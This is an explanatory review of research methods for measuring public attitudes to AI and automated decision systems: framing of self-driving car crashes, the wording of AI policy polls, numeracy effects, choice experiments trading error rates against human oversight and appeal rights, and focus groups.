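A news report about a crash can focus on the victim or on the technology's safety record. *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?* (Wong, 2019) compared the two approaches using 600 drivers, 400 from Britain and 200 from Hong Kong. Each driver read one of two invented reports. Both opened with the same account of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, Jordan Brown, who ran into the road.

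One version went on to describe Brown, who was dressed for a job interview and trying to pick up a document she had dropped. It ended by stating, without figures, that self-driving cars had greatly reduced accidents. The other version described the car's sensors and reported that in six years such cars had cut crashes by 22% and prevented about 55,000 deaths in 12 countries.

Drivers then rated the safety of self-driving cars on a five-point scale. The average was 2.72 after the story about the victim and 2.90 after the statistics, both on the unsafe side of the midpoint. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. General optimism about technology accounted for about 12%. The British and Hong Kong drivers did not differ significantly.

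The experiment can't show what caused the small difference, because the two reports differed in emotional detail, in numbers and in what they explained about the car. It also doesn't test framing alone, because drivers who read the statistics had learned more about the cars' safety record, which is a good reason to rate them safer. An experiment by Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, also mixed framing with information. The negative version emphasised crashes by self-driving cars, while the positive version compared those crashes with the record of human drivers. The framing changed how likely people said they were to use a self-driving car, but the comparison is itself relevant information.

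A thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* shows what a death total can leave out. Suppose self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. One headline is about 30,000 lives saved, and another is about lawbreaking robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren. People who object after reading the second headline have learned who died and how. Both facts can affect whether a risk is acceptable, so the objection is not just a framing effect.

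Wong also varied the respondent's viewpoint in a second experiment, in which 399 drivers considered two cars negotiating for space on a partly blocked road. Some read about "you" and others about "the driver in Car A". Where the wording made a significant difference, those who read "you" were mostly less willing to give way. Surveys that ask what "a driver" should accept may therefore get more generous answers than those that ask what the respondent would accept.

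### Who gets the blame

People can judge the same accident differently depending on whether the driver was human or automated. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested this in three experiments, reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026). In two, a vehicle departed from normal driving to avoid a danger or help traffic flow, for example by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass, with good or bad results. In the third, the vehicle refrained from such a manoeuvre.

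Participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and trusted them less, when the manoeuvre was illegal. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. A regulator therefore cannot correct survey answers by subtracting a single penalty for automation. Earlier experiments also conflicted, with some finding no extra blame for automated vehicles.

Legal terms might also affect how people assign blame. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a registered trial with 6,200 people in South Korea. Each participant judges six crashes, divides the fault between the two parties and sets compensation for pain and suffering. For 4,200 people the cases use legal terms such as "plaintiff" and "comparative negligence", and for the other 2,000 they use everyday language about responsibility. Any difference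 between the groups may not come from wording alone, because the first group also watches a video about civil litigation or the purpose of liability law, and the researchers added the second group later.

### Ratings, forced choices and stated costs

People can rate any number of things as very important, but a forced choice makes them give something up. Two American surveys from 2026 show how much this matters for questions about AI rules. One was sponsored by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes new ways of governing AI, and the other by the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls to inform policymakers. Fathom's *New Poll* links its results to state bills on independent verification of AI products.

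Fathom surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 90% rated child safety "very important". The survey then added a downside to some principles. For accountability for harm, it added "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and for verification, "even if it slows innovation". With this wording, 87% still considered accountability important, and 86% still considered verification important.

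Fathom concludes that support "barely moved" when people saw the costs, but the costs were vague and the first would fall on companies. Agreement weakened when respondents had to choose between two desirable outcomes. On child safety, they were split between verifying products before launch and releasing them faster with continued monitoring. They also split 49% to 41% between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and full American control. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to cede control.

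The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording. Three questions asked, "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?", and each offered two of these three options:

- **No regulation:** users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and "producers of the models would not face additional regulation".
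- **Regulatory guardrails:** the makers of the most advanced models "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards", including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building more powerful systems than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe.

Three similar questions asked about data centres in the respondent's community.

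| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or data centres without AI rules | 73% | 6% |

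A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters would choose a ban on more powerful AI, or that only 21% would, depending on the alternatives. The answers are consistent because most voters prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Answers about data centres also depend on the options offered. A result for one option is therefore of little use unless readers know the alternative.

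These questions give voters no argument against regulation, although the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes them as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and loss of control but no drawback, such as slower or more expensive products, and the no-regulation option mentions no benefit. The 78% therefore shows that voters prefer some safeguards to none when the safeguards appear to have no drawbacks.

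Other questions in the survey did include objections. One mentioned critics' view that government safety testing could "slow down American AI development", and 59% supported the testing while 23% opposed it. Another mentioned that compulsory tests before release might slow innovation, and 71% were in favour. These proposals differ from the guardrails option, so comparing the results can't show how much mentioning a drawback changes support. But the results do suggest that majority support remains when a question includes a brief counterargument.

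The institute got its highest figure, 86%, when it asked people to agree or disagree that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The statement did not specify the switch's price or who would control it. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Some of the 84% who agreed may have accepted only one of them.

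Pollsters that don't campaign on AI policy have found similar patterns. Gallup found that Americans prefer to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries on AI and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. This supports Fathom's finding that international cooperation divides people more than safety does.

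Most people may also choose a compromise option if the question offers one. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Of the respondents, 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. The question did not mention that a second reading might take longer or cost more, or whether it would catch more errors. The answers show that people like having both, but not how much they would pay or how long they would wait to have a human involved.

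### When rewording changes little

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions in the poll, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", could have alarmed people. YouGov then surveyed another 1,000 people without those questions at the start. The new poll listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let respondents call the outcome impossible. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

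YouGov also randomly assigned the second group to three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned an open letter by technology leaders, and 60% when it added the critics' case. With only about 330 people per version, the test could have missed a real difference of several points. In the first poll, 69% had supported a pause when the question mentioned only the letter, eight points more than in the second. Different preceding questions or fading news coverage could explain that drop.

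Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed 2,444 American adults days later. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and 51% supported a pause. Support therefore seems fairly robust, varying by about 20 points across these polls.

Changing a question's meaning had larger effects. An earlier YouGov poll set no time limit, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Elsey and Moss added time limits, only 9% considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. They also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 28% worried a fair amount or more. "Concern" in a poll may mean that respondents think an outcome would be terrible, that they think it is likely, or that they worry about it day to day.

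Polls can differ widely even when their wording is similar. Elsey and Moss found 70% support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier and found 55%.

### Trouble with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a psychiatric patient was to become violent after leaving hospital. Some read that 10% of similar patients became violent, and others read that 10 out of every 100 did. Among less numerate participants, those who read the percentage judged the risk to be lower than those who read the count, perhaps because "10 out of 100" makes people picture violent patients. Highly numerate participants gave similar judgments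 in both formats. The choice of format in surveys about failure rates could therefore exaggerate or understate respondents' tolerance, especially among the less numerate.

Scope insensitivity means that people fail to adjust their answers when the size of a problem changes, for example when a risk becomes ten times larger. In a 1993 American experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have based their answers on the image of a dying bird and largely ignored the number of birds.

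Answers to risk ladders are more sensitive than this. The South Koreans surveyed by Liu and colleagues responded to the ratio by which the death rate fell, not the number of lives saved. Each tenfold cut raised acceptance of self-driving cars by about 22 percentage points, wherever the cut began. In a population of a million, going from 1 death per 1,000 people to 1 per 10,000 saves 900 lives a year, while going from 1 per million to 1 per 10 million saves about one.

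The ladder may have made respondents more sensitive to the death rate, because each person judged all eight rates and it was obvious that the answers should vary. If separate groups each saw only one rate, as in the bird experiment, people might accept a rate of 1 in 100,000 almost as readily as 1 in a million. A regulator should know whether this happens before using such answers to choose between two thresholds.

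### Checks and remedies

The most direct way to detect a wording effect is a split sample, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Reliably detecting a five-point difference takes roughly 1,500 people per version. *The AI Safety Majority* refers to split-sample experiments, but its published results show no subsamples for the regulation questions, so it is unclear which comparisons were between separate groups. A split sample can't show which version is right, so if support is 57% with one fair wording and 69% with another, researchers should report the range.

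Researchers can reduce the problem by giving several formats together. In the example above, they could tell respondents that human drivers kill about 39,300 people a year and that self-driving cars would kill about 31,400, which is 20% fewer. Respondents would then not have to guess the baseline, the remaining deaths or the relative change. *Cognitive and Affective Processing of Risk Information* describes an experiment that compares ways of presenting a pedestrian's risk of being hit by a car, including counts, tables, graphs and maps. Control groups receive no risk information, so researchers can tell whether a format changes people's judgements at all.

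Good evidence shows that pictures help people understand risks. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic, in *Who profits from visual aids* (2010), added icons or bars to numerical information about medical risks. Understanding improved substantially when the picture showed everyone at risk as well as those harmed. People with poor numeracy who could read graphs well benefited most. Better understanding removes one reason for answers to change with the format, though it doesn't guarantee stable preferences.

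Consistency checks can identify answers that deserve less weight. Someone who accepts a death rate of 1 in 10,000 should also accept 1 in 100,000 from the same system. In YouGov's second extinction poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming a cause probably increased the number of people who reported concern.

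Elsey and Moss also checked whether respondents were hiding a belief that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years. They asked what share of Americans held this belief, because people who hide an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, close to the 9% who expressed the belief themselves, so there was little sign that many were hiding it.

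## Choice experiments that trade failure rates against oversight

Quinnipiac's question about medical scans let people add a human to the AI with no apparent drawback. A choice experiment, also called a conjoint survey, can describe the version with a human as slower or less accurate. People's choices then show roughly how many extra errors they would accept in return for human oversight.

### How the design works

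Researchers first list the features that might matter and the levels, or values, that each can take. For an algorithm that decides benefit claims, the features might be the number of wrong decisions per 1,000, the waiting time, and whether an official reviews each decision. A computer picks a random level for each feature to create a description called a profile. Respondents see two profiles side by side in a table, choose the one they prefer, and move on to a new pair.

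Varying features at random separates those that usually go together. In real life, a system with human review may also be slower and more expensive, so if people dislike it, it is hard to tell why. In the experiment, review appears as often with short waits as with long ones. If people choose profiles with review more often, the review itself must be the reason.

Political scientists usually analyse the choices by calculating average marginal component effects. Each effect is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature moves from a baseline level to another. The calculation averages over all respondents and all combinations of the other features. If people choose profiles with human review 56% of the time and profiles without it 44% of the time, the effect of review is 12 percentage points.

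Economists more often use a random utility model, which assumes that people choose whichever option gives them more utility, or satisfaction. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), an economics paper, sets out a general version. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of an option to a given person is:

*U* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + γ*m* + ε

Each *x* is the level of a feature, such as 1 if there is human review and 0 if there isn't, and each β is the weight the person gives that feature. The cost is *m*, and its weight, γ, is negative because people dislike costs. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the choice.

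Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. Suppose a feature adds β to a person's utility, and each extra dollar of price changes it by γ, which is negative. A price increase of −β/γ dollars exactly cancels the gain from the feature, so it is the most the person would pay for it. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) defines it as the extra money the average respondent would pay for a level of a feature over its base level. If γ is instead the weight on each extra error, −β/γ is the largest number of extra errors the person would accept in return for the feature.

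Researchers usually estimate the weights with a logit model, which relies on a standard assumption about ε. If *V* is an option's utility without ε, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(*V*₁ − *V*₂)). A conditional logit estimates one set of weights for everyone, while a mixed logit lets the weights differ between people and estimates how widely they vary.

### A worked example

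Suppose researchers test algorithms that decide benefit claims and estimate these weights, which are invented for illustration:

- **Human review of each decision:** β = 0.6
- **Each extra wrong decision per 1,000:** γ = −0.05

The exchange rate is −0.6/−0.05, or 12. The average respondent would accept 12 more wrong decisions per 1,000 in return for human review.

We can check this by comparing a system that makes 10 errors per 1,000 without review with one that makes 22 errors per 1,000 with review. The first has a utility of 10 × −0.05 = −0.5. The second has a utility of 0.6 + 22 × −0.05, which is also −0.5, so people would split evenly between them. If the reviewed system made 15 errors, its utility would be −0.15, and the formula predicts that 59% of people would choose it.

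Average marginal component effects can give a similar exchange rate. If review raised the probability of choosing a system by 12 percentage points and each extra error lowered it by 1 point, review would again offset 12 extra errors.

The question must make clear that the errors are those left after review. Otherwise respondents may assume that the reviewer will catch many of them. Someone who expects an official to catch half of 22 errors thinks they are accepting 11, only one more than the 10 made by the system without review.

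### What people would give up for human involvement

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing permit applications. Every system combined an algorithm with an official. Each respondent judged five pairs of systems for work visas, then five pairs for parking permits. The council issued the parking permits either by location, which gave officials little discretion, or by need, which gave them a lot.

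The features included the algorithm's accuracy, how much of the decision the official made, whether applicants could appeal, the cost, and whether information about the algorithm was available. The first three rows below show how many percentage points each change added to the probability of choosing a system. The last two convert these effects into points of accuracy, assuming each point between 80% and 99% mattered equally.

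| | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | 4 | 3 | 1 (no clear effect) |
| Appeal possible | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Accuracy people would give up for the official's involvement | 4 points | 4 points | Unclear |
| Accuracy people would give up for an appeal | 10 points | 14 points | More than 19 points |

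People would accept about 40 more wrong visa decisions per 1,000 to have an official make most of the decision, and about 95 more to have a right of appeal. They seem to have cared more about whether an applicant can challenge a decision than about who makes it. Horvath and colleagues emphasise that accuracy and cost mattered more than having a human in the process, but the right of appeal, which people valued highly, is also a form of oversight.

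These exchange rates are rough. The estimate for officials in the low-discretion parking case is weakly significant. The accuracy figure described the algorithm's decisions, so some respondents may have expected the official to correct its mistakes. The levels of human involvement are also hard to picture, because it isn't clear what it means for an algorithm to make 75% of a decision.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people mind inaccuracy less, but found little evidence of this. People would trade some accuracy for an official's involvement, but lower accuracy put them off about as much when an official was involved as when none was.

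In a welfare benefits experiment reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) told some British participants that claimants could ask for redress if they felt a rejection was unfair. Participants believed this, but it didn't make them more willing to let AI decide. One possible reason is that people already assume they can appeal against a benefit decision. In the permit experiment, participants often compared a system that allowed appeals with one that ruled them out, which made the difference easy to notice.

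Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, studied human control across five uses of AI: armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. In October 2022, 1,008 American adults each read four descriptions of such systems. The descriptions varied in how much the AI did alone, whether it was correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time, and who regulated it. Respondents rated their support for and trust in each system on five-point scales, instead of choosing between pairs of systems.

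Raising accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.13 points compared with full human control. Avoiding full autonomy was therefore worth about 5 percentage points of accuracy, close to what having an official was worth in the British permit experiment. Systems that could switch between human and machine control got about as much support as fully human ones, so people seem to have cared more about a human being able to take over than about a human doing all the work.

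Kreps and colleagues mainly studied whether people support AI they don't trust. They found that support exceeded trust by about 5% of the scale for every use. Support was highest for police surveillance. Who regulated the AI made no clear difference.

### Child protection, medicine and weapons

Choice experiments have produced fewer exchange rates for decisions where a mistake can kill someone. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned experiment to estimate such rates, in which British adults would choose between computer programs that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate.

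Respondents first learn that, for every 100 children referred, social workers alone miss 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each program reduces each kind of mistake by between 0 and 10 cases. The programs also differ in how much the public can find out about them and how well they explain individual predictions. Some only recommend a decision, while others make a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it.

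The results would show how many more missed children or wrongly investigated families people would accept in return for each safeguard. Separating the two kinds of mistake is better than using a single accuracy figure, because someone might accept five unnecessary investigations but not one missed child. The experiment can't measure how much people value having any human involvement, because every option includes a social worker.

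The trial's registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), lists a planned sample of 2,211 participants for July and August 2025. The entry contains no results, and none appear to have come out since.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a 2021 experiment on medical AI by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, in which human involvement and explanations mattered more to people than accuracy. But the profiles described the AI's accuracy only in words, such as "somewhat better" than a physician's judgement. Respondents may have thought the improvement was small, and researchers can't convert "somewhat better" into a number of errors.

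For weapons, the closest evidence seems to come from Kreps and colleagues' experiment, in which armed drones got about as much support as self-driving cars. The main estimates of the effects of accuracy and autonomy are averages over all five uses, so they don't show how much accuracy people would give up for human control of a drone. It is also unclear what respondents thought "correct 90% of the time" meant for a drone.

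### Which errors people mind most

A decision algorithm can fail in different ways, and making one error rarer often makes another more common. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) measured how 9,030 American adults weighed different errors. Half considered decisions about which defendants to release from jail before trial, and the rest considered bank loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. A pair could be two humans, two algorithms, or one of each.

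Each profile gave three rates. One was the share of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker mistakenly released them, or the share of borrowers who defaulted. The other two were the shares of low-risk white people and low-risk minority people whom the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson also measured unfairness as the gap between the last two rates. The table shows how much a one-point increase in each reduced the probability that respondents chose a decision-maker.

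| One-point increase in | Pre-trial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Wrongful jailing or refusal of minority people | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Wrongful jailing or refusal of white people | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

Cutting the crime rate by one percentage point was therefore worth about as much to people as avoiding a 0.8-point rise in the wrongful jailing rate for both groups. The crime and jailing rates are shares of different populations, so this doesn't mean that people valued one crime about as much as one wrongful jailing. The label "crime rate" may also have drawn more attention than the technical term "false positive rate".

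Fairness between groups had the smallest effect. Respondents valued removing a 20-point gap between the two groups only as much as cutting both groups' rates of wrongful jailing by 3 points. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, also found that support for algorithms designed to reduce gaps between groups fell sharply as they became less accurate than the alternative.

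Bansak and Paulson got a different result when they asked respondents directly which goal mattered most in pre-trial decisions. More chose equal false positive rates for both groups (26%) than a low false positive rate overall (20%). People may support fairness more in principle than when it requires a trade-off, or they may give the answer they think others expect. They may also have overlooked the gap between the groups' rates in the experiment, because they had to subtract one rate from the other to see it. However, respondents who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree gave fairness no more weight than the rest.

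Respondents in the experiment also preferred humans to algorithms that performed equally well on average. They chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm, and the bank manager 4.3 points more often. Bansak and Paulson calculate that an algorithm's decisions would have to lead to a crime rate 8 percentage points lower than a judge's for people to choose the two equally often.

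That estimate of 8 points looks about twice as high as it should be, apparently because it doesn't account for the judge losing every comparison that an algorithm gains. A 7.6-point lead means that judges won about 53.8% of the comparisons and algorithms 46.2%, so algorithms needed only another 3.8 points to reach half. Each one-point cut in an algorithm's crime rate gained it about one point, so a crime rate around 4 points lower should be enough.

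Either way, this is the value of replacing an algorithm with a human, not of adding human review, because the decision-makers were either entirely human or entirely automated. Many real systems instead give a recommendation to an official.

### Faster decisions and the people who bear the mistakes

Dong and colleagues studied speed, a benefit that governments often claim for AI. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans considered an AI program that decided welfare claims one to six weeks faster than the usual eight weeks but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more of them than public servants did. They rated their preference between a public servant and the AI. On average, they would accept a 2.4-percentage-point loss of accuracy for each week saved. In a second study, with 1,462 people in the UK and a usual wait of four weeks, the figure was 5 points.

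British and American participants would give up nearly the same amount of accuracy for the same percentage cut in waiting time, about 0.2 points for each 1% of the wait. Measured per week, the British seem twice as willing to trade accuracy for speed, because a week was a quarter of their wait and only an eighth of the Americans'. People may have responded to the proportion of time saved instead of the number of weeks, much as Liu and colleagues' South Korean respondents responded to the ratio between death rates.

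The third study, a paired-choice experiment with 800 Americans, varied both speed and accuracy by percentages and also gave an exchange rate of about 0.2. However, the survey described the AI's chance of wrongly rejecting a claim as, for example, "10% higher" than a baseline of 30%. Respondents could have read this as 33% or 40%, so the agreement with the other studies may be partly a coincidence.

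People who were claiming benefits were less willing than others to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in both the American and British studies. In the paired choices, claimants cared almost as much about accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much about speed.

In each study, half of the participants answered as they thought a member of the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, even when Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants in Britain judged non-claimants' views correctly on average. A government that relied on a representative sample would therefore mostly measure the preferences of people who will never receive a wrong decision and who can't reliably speak for claimants. The average would hide the views of claimants, who are the bystanders described in the opening section.

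### Which systems people would prohibit

Features other than errors and oversight also affect whether people want to allow a system. In a 2019 survey reported in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) showed 932 people in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China five pairs of algorithms each and asked which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms differed in where they were used, their effects on jobs, how they handled personal data, whether they discriminated, how easy they were to understand, and whether they made choices between humans and things.

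| Change in the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | No clear effect | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the probability that people chose to prohibit an algorithm. India's unemployment figure is for a somewhat high risk. People in all five countries cared about jobs, but concern about privacy and discrimination varied much more between countries. In Germany, creating new jobs would not have made up for collecting data without consent, but in China it would have.

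These results don't show how people trade failure rates against oversight, because Ehret didn't vary error rates or human review. The samples were also small and came from online panels, and the Indian participants were mostly educated men from cities. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so their choices show which one they objected to more, but not whether they would have banned it if they could have allowed both.

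### Answers depend on the range of levels

An exchange rate applies only to the levels that respondents saw. The British permit experiment tested algorithms that were 80% to 99% accurate, and people would give up about 4 points of accuracy for an official's involvement. Applying this rate to an algorithm that makes 1 error per 1,000 decisions would imply that people would accept 41 errors per 1,000, but no respondent considered such a choice. In the parking case based on need, people valued an appeal more than the largest improvement in accuracy on offer, so they would have given up more than 19 points for it, but we can't tell how much more.

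The range of rates shown may also influence how much each error seems to matter. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, crime rates ran from 10% to 50% for pre-trial release, and default rates ran from 0% to 10% for loans. Moving from the best crime rate to the worst reduced the probability of choosing a decision-maker by 44 points, and moving from the best default rate to the worst reduced it by 43, so each percentage point mattered about four times as much for loans. The other features show a similar pattern.

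People more likely judged whether a rate was high or low compared with the others they had seen, because it is hard to believe that they consider a wrongly refused loan several times as serious as a wrongful stay in jail. This resembles the scope insensitivity in the bird experiment. If they did judge rates this way, researchers could change the number of errors people appear to accept by choosing a wider or narrower range of rates. Randomly assigning respondents to different ranges for the same decision would test this. Until someone does, the similar values placed on human involvement in the British permit experiment and Kreps and colleagues' study deserve some caution, because the two used similar ranges of accuracy.

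A regulator should test failure rates close to those a real system could achieve. When failures are very rare, this means asking people about small probabilities, which they find difficult.

### Averages that hide disagreement

An average marginal component effect doesn't show what most people prefer, because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. A minority with strong views can therefore outweigh a majority with mild ones. The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik made this criticism, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons explains.

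Suppose 40 out of 100 people always choose a system with human review over one without it. The other 60 slightly prefer systems without review but choose mostly for other reasons, so review lowers their probability of choosing a system by only 10 points. The average effect is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10, or 34 points in favour of review. A newspaper could truthfully report that review greatly increases public support, even though 60% of people would vote against it if everything else were equal.

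The 40 people in this example also have no exchange rate, because no reduction in errors would persuade them to give up human review. Averaging their choices with everyone else's would still produce one, such as 30 extra errors per 1,000. Readers could then conclude that a good enough algorithm would satisfy the public without human review, even though two in five people would reject it however well it performed.

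Respondents in real experiments are divided in similar ways. In Bansak and Paulson's pre-trial scenario, the modest average preference for human judges combines opposing views. About a third of respondents believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at preventing crime, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% believed the same of human judges and chose the judge 63% of the time. Republicans preferred the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

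A mixed logit can reveal such differences by estimating how much the weights vary between people. Latent class analysis sorts respondents into groups that choose in similar ways, which can help identify those who ignore a feature or refuse to trade it. Dennison, Wright and colleagues used latent class analysis in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* to study how the British public weighs deaths prevented against false positives, missed cancers and unnecessary diagnoses. Experiments on AI could use this method too, and could also include a "neither" option for people who find both systems unacceptable.

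### Hypothetical choices

Respondents don't have to live with the systems they choose. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical surveys, perhaps especially for public goods. They could also overstate how many errors they would accept, since it is easy to accept 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000 when they affect someone else. However, a comparison in immigration policy found that the features that influenced people's choices in an experiment had similar effects on real decisions. Evidence of how people buy and use AI can help to check stated choices, but ordinary citizens never choose the algorithm that a court or council uses.

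The experiments also give people clearer information than they would normally have. Horvath and colleagues point out that citizens rarely see a table of a system's accuracy, cost and appeal rights, and may not look for one. The exchange rates therefore reflect informed choices and may not predict how people react when a system is introduced.

Comparing several features at once is also demanding. Only about 80% of people make the same choice when they see the same pair again, according to research that Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites. The social care experiment checks for such inconsistency by repeating the first pair at the end with the two programs swapped. Random mistakes make every feature appear to matter less than it does. If they weaken all the effects equally, the exchange rates stay the same because they are ratios. But if tired respondents look only at the error rate and skip the details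 of oversight, the experiment will understate how many errors people would accept in return for more oversight.

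## Focus groups and the influence of the moderator

A choice experiment can show that some people never give up human review, but not why. They may distrust the organisation behind the system, want someone to blame when it fails, or remember a computer error that nobody would correct. In a focus group, a few people discuss such views in their own words with a moderator. The moderator chooses the topics and their order, so researchers also need to know how much the moderator influenced the answers.

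### How a focus group works

Researchers usually recruit six to ten people per group and run several groups, stopping when new ones add few new ideas. They choose people for their relevant experience rather than at random. A study of driverless taxis might hold separate groups for wheelchair users, parents of young children, cyclists and taxi drivers. For a benefits algorithm, it makes sense to separate claimants from non-claimants, because in Dong and colleagues' experiments non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide.

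The moderator works from a topic guide, a list of questions and prompts for a session of an hour or two. The questions normally go from broad to narrow. The moderator might first ask how people get around now, then what they would want to know before driverless taxis came to their street, and only then give a failure rate. Neutral prompts such as "Does anyone see it differently?" keep people talking without suggesting an answer.

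Afterwards, researchers transcribe the recording and code the transcript, which means labelling each passage by theme, such as "wants someone to blame" or "doubts company figures". Ideally, two people code the same passages separately and compare their labels. If they often disagree, the labels are too vague.

Discussion is good at revealing the conditions people attach to a risk. Most respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred an AI agent that asks permission in high-stakes matters. In a focus group, a moderator can ask participants which payments should need approval and whether they would accept a weekly spending limit instead.

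Focus groups also make it easier to interpret refusals, such as those of the DG Cities respondents who would not use even a much safer automated vehicle. Someone who refuses because they enjoy driving may not object to other people using robotaxis, while someone who thinks companies hide crashes might change their mind if an independent body published the figures.

Focus groups can't show how common a view is. If five of the eight people in a group want a remote operator who can stop a self-driving car, it doesn't follow that 63% of the public does. The eight are not a random sample, and their answers are not independent, because people hear what others say before they speak. Silence could mean agreement, boredom or reluctance to argue. Holding more groups would uncover more reasons for people's views but wouldn't solve these problems. To learn how many people share a reason, researchers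 have to put it in a survey.

### What discussions have added to surveys

The choice experiment on child protection planned in Britain would measure which errors and safeguards people care about, but not how they feel about the agency using the program. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops on child welfare algorithms with 83 Americans, including families involved with child welfare services, agency staff and service providers. General distrust of the existing system contributed to participants' discomfort with algorithms. A regulator who saw only the discomfort might demand a lower error rate, which would do little to reassure parents who distrust the agency itself.

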